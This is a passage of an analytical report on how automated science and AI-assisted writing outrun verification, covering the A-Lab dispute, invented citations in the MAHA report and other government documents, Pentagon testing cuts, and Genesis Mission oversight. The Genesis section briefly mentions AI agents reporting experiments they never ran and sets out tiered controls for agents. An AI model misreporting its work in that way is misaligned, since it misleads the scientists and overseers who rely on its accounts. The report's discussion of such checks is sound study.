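Academic labs trusted automated checks too much even before AI systems could write whole papers. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the system proposed another.

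Other chemists challenged the results within weeks. In March 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined each product in the journal *PRX Energy* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software's reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions ignored disorder. A prediction might put two metals in separate, fixed positions in a crystal when their atoms actually share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

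Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, replied that a person could analyse the samples more carefully than the software had, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had made most of the target powders, or something close to them. The dispute was about whether the products were new, and an experienced crystallographer could have examined 41 X-ray patterns before publication. Peer review at one of the world's leading journals didn't provide that check, and it was left to unpaid critics, who could do it because the team had published the X-ray data.

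### Authors get the credit and readers pay for the errors

An author gets a publication and perhaps a grant from a paper, and loses little if nobody traces an error in it. Suppose looking up every reference takes 90 minutes, 5% of AI-assisted papers contain an invented one, and a public correction would harm the author as much as losing 100 hours of work. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had acted on 1.6% of the affected papers. At that rate, the check saves the author an average of 0.05 × 0.016 × 100 = 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, which is far less than the 90 minutes it takes. If journals caught every invented reference, the check would save an average of five hours.

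Competition makes authors hurry even without AI. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits such a study unusually well because scientists deposit each structure in a public database, which records when they did the work and scores how well the structure fits the experimental data. One measure, resolution, describes the finest detail the experiment could detect, and researchers can't manipulate it.

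Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would earn, using only facts that scientists knew before they started. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the structures of these more promising proteins over two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. In a normal distribution, a drop of that size takes a structure from the middle to roughly the bottom quarter.

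Hill and Stein tested whether quality dropped with potential only because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at government-funded groups whose job was to solve many structures, and who had less interest in publishing first. Quality dropped less steeply with potential in those groups, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who were told to imagine a very competitive project said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

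Later scientists usually corrected the rushed work by solving the same protein's structure again, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, which the teams that had rushed didn't pay.

Scientists also overestimate the danger of being beaten to a result. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025) describes another survey by the same economists, in which structural biologists put their chance of being beaten at 27% and the resulting loss of citations at 59%. The real figures were 3% and about 21%. Multiplying the biologists' guesses gives an expected loss of 16% of their citations, while the true figure was about 0.6%. The risk is presumably higher for the most contested proteins, but many of these biologists would have gained by taking more time.

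### Why reviewers may withdraw

If authors check less, referees have to check more, and journals are struggling to find enough referees. Achim (2026) collects figures on this in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose by over 30%. On one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

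Journals more than doubled their invitations to reviewers during that last decline, so the total number accepted probably rose slightly. Acceptance rates had been falling since at least 2003, long before AI could write a paper. But a slowly growing supply of reviews can't keep up with submissions that grow by 20% a year. By You, Cao and Gurevych's formula, if reviewing stayed the same for one such year, a field that had just been keeping up would leave a sixth of its papers without a real check.

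Achim's model explains how cheaper writing could make the shortage worse even if editors do everything right. It assumes that:

- Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor doesn't. The editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive the paper is.
- The editor commits in advance to a rule that decides how closely to review a paper of a given scope, and chooses the rule that establishes the most knowledge.
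- Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more knowledge.
- AI makes papers cheaper to produce but doesn't make reviewing any easier.

Before AI, an ambitious paper was hard for a weak researcher to write, so ambition was a useful sign of quality. As writing gets easier, weak researchers can imitate strong ones. The editor can respond by demanding more of a paper before treating it as strong work, but longer and more ambitious papers take more time to review. Because close review is part of what makes imitation attractive, the editor also has to review strong papers less closely than they deserve and spend more time on weak ones. Eventually it may not be worth separating the two groups at all.

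Each hour of reviewing then verifies less knowledge, so reviewers offer fewer hours. If, for example, an hour verifies 10% less knowledge and reviewers offer 10% fewer hours, the total verified falls by 19%. Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, both the supply of reviewing and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may shrink. If the editor could see quality directly, the same technology would never reduce either.

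The weakest assumption in Achim's model is that AI doesn't help reviewers. Litvak's best AI reviewer found planted errors for about four cents each, and Achim's analysis implies that such tools would help, because reducing reviewer time per paper increases verified knowledge. His other remedies are better screening before review and a submission fee based on a paper's scope, which would make imitation expensive again. He also considers a market in which authors pay for the reviewing they use. A fee could shut out researchers with little money, an effect the model leaves out. The model also doesn't imply that society as a whole must lose, because cheaper research has its own benefits.

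Liu and colleagues model authors and reviewers who copy whatever works for others, whereas Achim's editor always responds in the best possible way. Authors either explore uncertain questions or write whatever is likely to be accepted, and reviewers either read carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing for acceptance works better once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and superficial reviewing works better once more than half of authors write for acceptance. If both shares start at 30%, the field will move back towards careful work, but if both start at 60%, it will move towards shortcuts, although nobody in it wants that outcome.

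In this example, the field gets worse again after a reform that reduces both shares from 80% to 60% ends, but it keeps improving if the reform gets both down to 30%. The model is only a warning, because nobody has measured where the thresholds lie in a real field.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv have tightened

The Decoder reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented references. For a researcher in physics or computing, that is a serious penalty and a far stronger deterrent than a small chance of a correction. arXiv's moderators also reject a much larger share of submissions than they did in 2022. According to Zhao and colleagues, references in rejected papers were 4.5 times as likely to be invented as those in accepted papers, so the moderators are catching some of the worst papers even without checking references.

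Publishers have moved more cautiously. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns a paper to its authors if any references look suspicious, and usually rejects it if more than a few do. In May, PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening all its submissions. Topaz and colleagues want every journal to check references automatically before peer review, and to check the papers it has already published.

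Editors disagree about how to punish authors for invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of leading medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, partly to make other authors more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would retract a paper only if the reference matters to its results, and Topaz takes a similar view. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would deter more authors, but it would also remove sound findings from the record because of a careless footnote. In an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal, at least nine of the 31 references were themselves invented or wrong, according to a report linked in Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*.

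Automatic screening can fix the problem of invented references by checking whether each cited paper exists. It can't check whether a real paper supports the claim it's cited for. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University considers unsupported citations the bigger problem.

It also wouldn't catch results from the wrong experiment. To catch those, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces each number in an AI-written paper back to the agent's files. When it certified a number, human checkers agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a journal couldn't reject a paper just because the program couldn't certify some of its numbers. A journal that used the program would need every author's code and logs, and someone to check the other three-quarters of the numbers by hand.

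## Military programmes: the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its smaller testing office

Chemists could challenge the A-Lab's claim to have made new materials because its team had published the X-ray data. Armed forces classify much of their research, so outsiders can rarely check it. Armed forces also have a stronger reason to hurry than universities do, because soldiers may die if an enemy fields a better weapon first.

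On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy for military AI that puts speed ahead of most other aims. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued it as a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. He makes this claim about military AI in general and does not estimate how often any particular system would make errors or how much loss they would cause.

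### Which parts concern scientific findings

Most of the strategy is about using software. Hegseth wants AI companies' latest models in service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A clerk who asks such a model to summarise a regulation isn't relying on a new scientific finding, and the same is true of most uses of GenAI.mil, a portal that gives three million staff access to commercial chatbots. A project called Agent Network will use AI agents to help plan campaigns and strike targets. Its mistakes could kill people, but they would be misjudgements about a particular battle rather than scientific errors.

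Open Arsenal comes much closer to science. It starts from technical intelligence, which analysts gather about foreign equipment by, for example, taking apart a captured missile or recording a radar's signals. In his one-line description, Hegseth promises to turn this intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Suppose an AI system concludes from recordings that a certain signal makes an enemy radar lose track of aircraft. That is an empirical finding, and if it is wrong, pilots may fly within range of a radar that can still track them. Engineers could reprogram a jammer and test the signal in a simulation within hours, but they would need much longer to test it on a captured radar or a realistic copy. Hegseth doesn't specify which checks should be done in those hours.

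Two other projects could produce findings about how to fight. Ender's Foundry will speed up AI simulations of combat, but their results are weak evidence if the model of the enemy is a guess. Swarm Forge will pair elite units with technology companies to discover and test new tactics, and this testing may well add checking. In the strategy, the Pentagon also promises to support the science platform of the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for AI in research.

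### Whether Hegseth called testing a blocker

Hegseth wants to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The last item suggests that he counts testing among the policies that get in the way, but he could also mean that other rules hold up testing. In a speech that month, quoted by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers to testing "operational risks" and promised to blow them up, which doesn't settle the question. Either way, a programme manager who wants a shorter test now has the secretary's support.

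The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. In an interview with WashingtonExec (2026), the procurement specialist Jessica Tillipman pointed out that Hegseth mentions no controls to compensate for a waiver. The board could, for example, require closer monitoring of a system that skipped a test.

As a substitute for slow testing, Hegseth proposes that operators try AI tools in the field, report back "within days not years" and receive frequent updates. Part of the check therefore comes after people have started relying on the tool. This suits an office chatbot, whose users will notice a badly completed travel form, far better than a jammer, whose crew may not learn whether it works until a war. Funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions, but a widely used tool can still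 give wrong answers.

So far the department has moved more slowly than Hegseth wanted. In January he promised that xAI's chatbot Grok would join GenAI.mil within the month. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August, after clearing the security level for sensitive unclassified data. The delay suggests that ambitious deadlines don't remove every check, though it isn't a direct test of the 30-day target, because adding a new supplier probably takes longer than updating an existing model.

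### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth shrank the Pentagon office that independently checks new weapons. The armed services test their own weapons, while the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation reviews their test plans and separately assesses whether each weapon works under realistic conditions. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, Congress created the office in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's deadly malfunctions in combat. The programmes the office has stopped overseeing include the Army's new rifle.

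The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the testing office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. GAO also lists the office's authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
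|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of posts at the testing office fell by two-thirds, then recovered to half its earlier level. Ten of the fifteen restored posts went to space and cyber. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) uses a higher starting figure from the same audit, 126 posts, of which 106 were filled, which makes the cut about three-quarters.

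The shorter list overstates the loss of oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided it no longer needed to watch others. The gap is clearer among programmes on a fast track that bypasses many of the usual steps, since the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests the law requires. A weapon built in a hurry from new intelligence would probably take that route.

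The remaining staff each have more programmes, some in fields they don't know well. They told GAO they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming radars, so they might struggle to judge the kind of finding Open Arsenal could produce.

The division responsible for the department's safe and lawful use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February. That finding comes from a second GAO audit, published in October and reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department had also not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each, and in three cases the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon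 AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected systems are weak evidence about the 378 that the department reports using, but anyone answering an auditor's questions about a system should know who monitors it.

Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor GAO's weapons audit shows that the US military has fielded a weapon based on an unchecked AI finding. GAO warned of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" but did not identify any such weapon.

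### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth said he was shrinking the office because it duplicated other people's work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and because the changes would save $300 million a year. Some former officials partly agree. One told Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* that safety was unlikely to suffer, because the services would keep running the tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) quotes Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, who valued the office but thought that "scaling it back might make some sense" because its scope had grown.

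Critics reply that the services and their contractors want their own programmes to succeed. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, told the magazine that an independent office keeps them honest. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, summed up the temptation as "No testers, no failures". In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, members of Congress complained that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts.

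The critics have the stronger case on independence. If the services test thoroughly and report honestly, a second reviewer adds little, but Congress created the office because it could not count on them to do so. The former official quoted by Defense One said a change in testing standards would be more serious than a loss of staff. The AI strategy has since given a board the power to waive any standard that isn't set by law.

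The board can't override the core of the system, which Congress has set in law. A major weapon programme can't go into full production until it has completed operational testing. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the services must promptly report the results of all their operational tests. The 2026 defence act also requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's duties. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a review of the act's AI provisions, lists new standards for the department's use of AI and a steering committee of senior officials among the act's requirements. But the testing office's mandate doesn't explicitly cover fast-track programmes, and GAO has asked Congress to consider whether it should.

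### Rivals, secrecy and other people's losses

A military that fears a rival is more reluctant to spend time on testing. In November 2025 Hegseth told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was offering to accept more failures among the weapons the department buys in exchange for fewer losses in combat. The trade makes sense if most of the hurried weapons work, but a weapon that fails in battle increases the operational risk he wants to reduce. Rivals can't see how much testing the other side does, so each may overestimate the other's speed and shorten its own tests to keep up.

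Secrecy reduces the penalty for a mistake. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth said that by 31 July 2026 the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. These reports had shown journalists and legislators which weapons failed their tests. The department's AI office has also become less open. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven, the department's main AI system for intelligence and command.

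When a fault is less likely to be exposed, the break-even error rate rises, so a programme office may gain by skipping a test it would otherwise have run. The lower chance of exposure does not make the weapon safer, because an enemy may still discover the fault and would have good reason to keep quiet and exploit it.

The people who approve a weapon seldom bear the worst consequences if it fails. Soldiers depend on it in combat, and civilians may die if it hits the wrong target. Foreign civilians can't vote against the government responsible and would find it hard to sue. In peacetime, decades can pass before anyone learns how a weapon performs in combat, because most weapons aren't fired at an enemy.

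### A torpedo with three hidden faults

The US Navy learned this with the Mark 14 torpedo, which its submarines carried into the Second World War. The torpedo's exploder was supposed to sense a ship's effect on the Earth's magnetic field and go off beneath the hull, breaking the ship in two. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy developed the exploder in extreme secrecy from 1922 and tested it with live warheads only twice, on 26 May 1926. One torpedo sank an old submarine, and the other passed underneath without exploding.

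After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, submarine crews began reporting torpedoes that missed, exploded too early or hit a ship without exploding. In his history of the navy's torpedoes, Frederick Milford describes three faults, each of which helped to hide the next.

The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. It measured its depth by water pressure, but water rushing past the hull lowered the pressure at the sensor, so the depth reading was too shallow and the torpedo dived. The navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had missed the error because its test recorder also measured pressure, at a spot where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount. The two instruments agreed because they shared an error, and an AI system and an AI reviewer might agree for the same reason. Newport also tested the torpedo with heads lighter than real warheads.

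In June 1942 submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through fishing nets and measured the depth of the holes, a method that didn't depend on pressure. They found a depth error of about eleven feet. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's weapons, had acknowledged an error of only four feet, and it criticised their method. It accepted the larger figure in August, after the head of the navy intervened.

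The magnetic exploder still failed often after the depth was corrected. It was sensitive to the slope of the Earth's magnetic field, which is different near the equator than at Newport. It did sink some ships, which made the fault harder to recognise. One captain switched it off on his first wartime patrol and got into trouble for it. Eighteen months later, on 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch it off too.

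Torpedoes then began to strike ships squarely without exploding. The contact mechanism came from a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. At 46 knots, a head-on hit had almost twice the force, enough to bend the firing-pin guides. Submariners confirmed the problem by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii. Lighter parts solved it, and the exploder was reliable by October 1943, 22 months after the United States entered the war.

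The navy tested its torpedoes so little largely because they were expensive. Each cost about $10,000, nearly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and few officers wanted to destroy one. Secrecy made the problem worse by isolating Newport from other engineers and keeping some details from the crews. Yet the navy's radar researchers also worked in secret, and in 1937 they shared their results with the army and Bell Telephone Laboratories. A military programme can therefore let outside experts look for mistakes while still hiding its work from an enemy.

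The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* partly defends the Bureau of Ordnance, which was developing much better exploders during the war. But those exploders arrived too late to excuse the Bureau for doubting the people who used its torpedoes in 1942. The article also describes how the US Navy blamed submarine captains for duds and apparent misses. The German navy had very similar torpedo faults, and courts martial there convicted four senior officers.

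### When armed forces pay for checking

The Pentagon has also paid for some of the strictest checks in existence. In 2012 its research agency, DARPA, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme to protect vehicles from hackers. Researchers wrote formal proofs about critical parts of the software for Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of friendly hackers six weeks and access to part of the helicopter's computer system, and they failed to take control of the aircraft. A later programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary software engineers use such proofs without years of specialist training.

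DARPA has paid to check science as well. Its SCORE programme funded the large replication project in the social and behavioural sciences that *Nature* published in 2026. The Pentagon uses such research in its planning, so wrong findings harm its plans. Another programme, Scientific Feasibility, supports automated tools that judge whether scientific claims are feasible. Those tools could help the department avoid spending money on an impossible weapon or overreacting to a rival's false claim of a breakthrough.

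These programmes show that an armed force will pay for verification when it expects to suffer from an error itself. Enemy hackers will search for flaws in a helicopter's software, and secrecy gives little protection. But DARPA develops methods and doesn't decide which tests a weapon must pass. A service in a hurry can ignore a good method, and a proof about software can't show that an enemy radar works the way an analyst thinks it does.

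Public evidence about China's military is too thin for a fair comparison. The People's Liberation Army doesn't publish audits like GAO's, so outsiders rely mostly on its journals, purchasing notices and official statements. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found defence experts worried about whether the military's AI would be reliable enough. Those worries don't show how much testing its programmes do, and the published record would look much the same whether the army tested carefully or hardly at all. The army did approve a COVID-19 vaccine for its own use in 2020, before the final trial, but that was a medical decision in an emergency. American officials who cite China's speed as a reason to test less are therefore comparing their own well-documented delays with a competitor whose checks and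 failures they may know little about.

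## National governments: the MAHA report and the Genesis Mission

Civilian departments publish much of the research they rely on, so outsiders can check it, whereas the Pentagon can classify the evidence behind a weapon. In February 2025 President Trump set up the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and gave it 100 days to assess the causes of chronic illness in American children. The commission published its report on 22 May. Kennedy said the report rested on "gold-standard" science and cited more than 500 studies and other sources.

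A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of those sources did not appear to exist. The news site's two reporters used methods open to anyone. They wrote to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, who replied that it was "not a real paper" that she or her colleagues had worked on. They looked up the journal issue given in the footnote and found no paper with that title. When they searched Google for the exact title of a paper on asthma drugs, the only result was the MAHA report. The commission had cited two more of the missing papers, both on drug advertising, to argue that advertisements led doctors to prescribe more psychiatric drugs to children.

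The reporters also found that the commission had misread real studies. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but that review did not cover therapy.

In an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, the *Washington Post* reported finding "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's products, in some of the report's web links. At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. The marker is strong evidence that someone used an OpenAI tool to collect some of the sources. It doesn't prove that the tool invented the missing sources, although they look like typical chatbot errors.

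### How the White House corrected the report

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and expressed complete confidence in Kennedy. Officials began replacing the file on the White House website the same day. They removed the AI markers and replaced the seven sources that NOTUS could not find. By the time NOTUS checked again, they had changed at least 18 references. They did not mark the changes, and they deleted notes about corrections they had made earlier that week.

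Some of the new references were wrong too. The commission now supported its claim about therapy with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that his research covered adults, not children. The commission had also claimed that doctors overprescribe asthma drugs in 25–40% of mild cases. It replaced this with a vaguer statement about "evidence of overprescription" and cited a real study of one Texas insurance programme. Harold Farber, who led the study, had already warned the reporters against using it to describe the whole country.

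The report's conclusions did not change, and Kennedy's department said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". In September 2025 the commission published a strategy that included closer supervision of drug advertising and a review of how doctors prescribe psychiatric drugs to children. Other research exists on both subjects, so these plans don't depend on the missing papers.

The tight deadline is a poor excuse for the fake citations. The Week's *White House tackles fake citations in MAHA report* cites Axios's estimate that the commission wrote the report in little more than three months. At a minute each, one person could have looked up all 522 references in under nine hours.

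A better explanation is that checking the references would not have changed what the officials claimed. A drug maker repeats a laboratory experiment because a bad result would change what it does next. When the officials' sources turned out not to exist, they kept their claims and looked for new sources, which suggests that they had settled on the claims first. For someone who has already decided, checking a reference only prevents embarrassment. The embarrassment here was mild, since Kennedy kept his job and the commission continued its work.

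### Invented references in other government documents

Other governments have made the same mistake. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a hospital staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, in which the consulting firm Deloitte attached real researchers' names to studies that didn't exist. The table lists the best-known cases.

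| Government | Document | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MAHA report, May 2025 | Corrected without notice; main claims kept |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Deloitte's health staffing plan, May 2025 | Deloitte promised corrections and stood by its advice |
| Australia | Deloitte's review of a welfare compliance system, July 2025 | Corrected; Deloitte refunded part of its fee |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Ten-year education plan, August 2025 | Education department promised corrections |
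| South Africa | Draft national AI policy, April 2026 | Withdrawn |
| United States | Teen pregnancy grant notices, June 2026 | Blocked by a court for now |

In all six cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. In three, the authors or the department defended the conclusions and treated the references as a minor matter. South Africa's minister withdrew the whole document, but it was only a draft, and invented references are especially awkward in a policy on AI.

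Kennedy's department issued the American grant notices 13 months after the MAHA report. They set new conditions for organisations that run programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, including that they teach "body literacy", or how a healthy body functions. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the department supported the idea with seven references. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations and local governments that sued, checked them all. Two of the papers did not exist. Three more references named real authors but the wrong journals, and similar papers by those authors didn't support the department's claims.

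Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued on 19 August. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reports that he found the new conditions "likely arbitrary and capricious", partly because the government had offered too little evidence for them. The court's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops the department from applying its 2026 policy until the case ends.

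The law made the difference. Congress reserves 75% of the programme's money for approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the department had admitted that standards for teaching body literacy were almost entirely absent. Cooper accepted that officials may hold their own views about teenage pregnancy, but said they had to give reasons for the conditions they imposed. The MAHA report imposed no conditions, so nobody could ask a judge to strike it down. The plaintiffs in the grants case also had a financial reason to pay lawyers to read the footnotes. According to K-12 Dive, the department had told 53 of 66 grant recipients in June that it was cancelling their funding.

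The department had evidently not begun checking its references routinely after the MAHA episode. If it loses the case, it will have a stronger reason to check them for decisions that people can challenge in court.

### What the Genesis Mission demands

Governments also pay for research, and they can hurry the scientists who do it. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order to speed up science with AI. He wrote that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" and that the effort was comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

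The Department of Energy runs the mission through its 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and large collections of scientific data. The order requires the department to connect these computers and data in a single platform, where AI agents will test hypotheses and run experiments in robotic laboratories. Trump gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines.

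| Days from order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges |
| 90 | 22 February | Identify available computers |
| 120 | 24 March | Choose the first data and models |
| 240 | 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments |
| 270 | 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 365 | 24 November | Report to the president, then every year |

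The mission's overall goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That requires growth of about 7% a year. A wrong finding contributes nothing towards the goal if productivity means reliable knowledge, but if officials count papers, it contributes as much as a right one until someone retracts it.

The yearly report to the president must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but it doesn't have to include how many findings other scientists confirmed. Trump's order has detailed rules for cybersecurity and for vetting the platform's users, but none for validating the AI systems' discoveries. It also lists evaluating experimental results among the jobs for AI agents.

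This omission leaves existing checks in place. The laboratories still have their own review procedures, and in May 2025, the day after the MAHA report came out, Trump had signed another order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which directs federal agencies to use reproducible research and unbiased peer review. But that order leaves enforcement to senior officials chosen by the head of each agency, who may want a particular result.

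### Who checks the mission's results

The scientists who build the mission's AI agents have thought harder about errors than the order's drafters did. *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of July slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, includes advice from a working meeting on agents. The advice is to use four levels of control and to give an agent more freedom only as evidence of its reliability builds up.

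| Level | Typical work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literature searches, exploring data, proposing hypotheses | Activity log, spending limit, approved tools; human review optional |
| 2 | Long analyses or simulations whose course is uncertain | Review of the plan, checkpoints, approval for costly steps |
| 3 | Established, repeatable procedures | Fixed software versions, repeated tests, signed files |
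| 4 | Expensive or dangerous equipment | Fixed protocol, limited permissions, independent monitoring, off switch |

The controls get stricter as a run becomes more expensive or dangerous. A literature search is cheap and harmless in itself, so it falls under level 1, where human review is optional. But a bad literature search may be enough to put invented papers into a government report. The level of checking should also depend on how people will use the result.

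The same slides recommend recording every serious run in full, including the plan, tool calls, errors and human corrections, so that a reviewer can replay it. Such a record would help catch agents that report experiments they did not run, a fault Lee, Kim and colleagues found in AI-written papers. The slides also recommend that experts review results and that a sample be audited. But these are only recommendations, and the laboratories' researchers are under pressure to move fast. The slides quote Darío Gil, the energy under secretary who directs the mission, promising "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable". They also ask funding applicants which ten-year problem they could solve in two years.

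Compressing ten years into two is safe if AI removes the waiting between experiments, but more dangerous where the check itself takes time. For example, if a new reactor material has to last 20 years, engineers can use accelerated tests instead of waiting, but these may miss slow kinds of damage.

### What the mission had delivered by late 2026

In its first year the mission produced far more funding and infrastructure than findings. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million of awards within three weeks of the order, largely to national laboratories. In June, Gil told Axios that the Department of Energy had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). By July the total commitment had passed $5 billion and more than 15 agencies had joined, according to the White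 House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In October, the Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The platform also began to take shape. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* describes the launch of the American Science Cloud, a shared system for federal research. CDO Magazine reports that the platform will give users access to leading AI models, simulation agents and laboratory data. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* already described the platform as an instrument that "rapidly turns ideas into trustworthy scientific output", although most of the projects had only just received their money.

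The clearest physical result is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, announced it in June and called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform (NNSA, 2026). Engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing faster and at lower cost. AI shortened the work before the test but didn't replace the test, much as with Insilico's lung drug. A failed flight is also easier to notice than a wrong theory about a material, which could go undetected for years.

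Gil has reason to want more such successes soon. He told Axios that the mission needs more money from Congress and its own law to survive future political changes. Zhang reports that Gil has also had to deny that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. Because he must defend a budget every year, an announcement this year helps him more than a confirmed result in five years.

### China and the European Union

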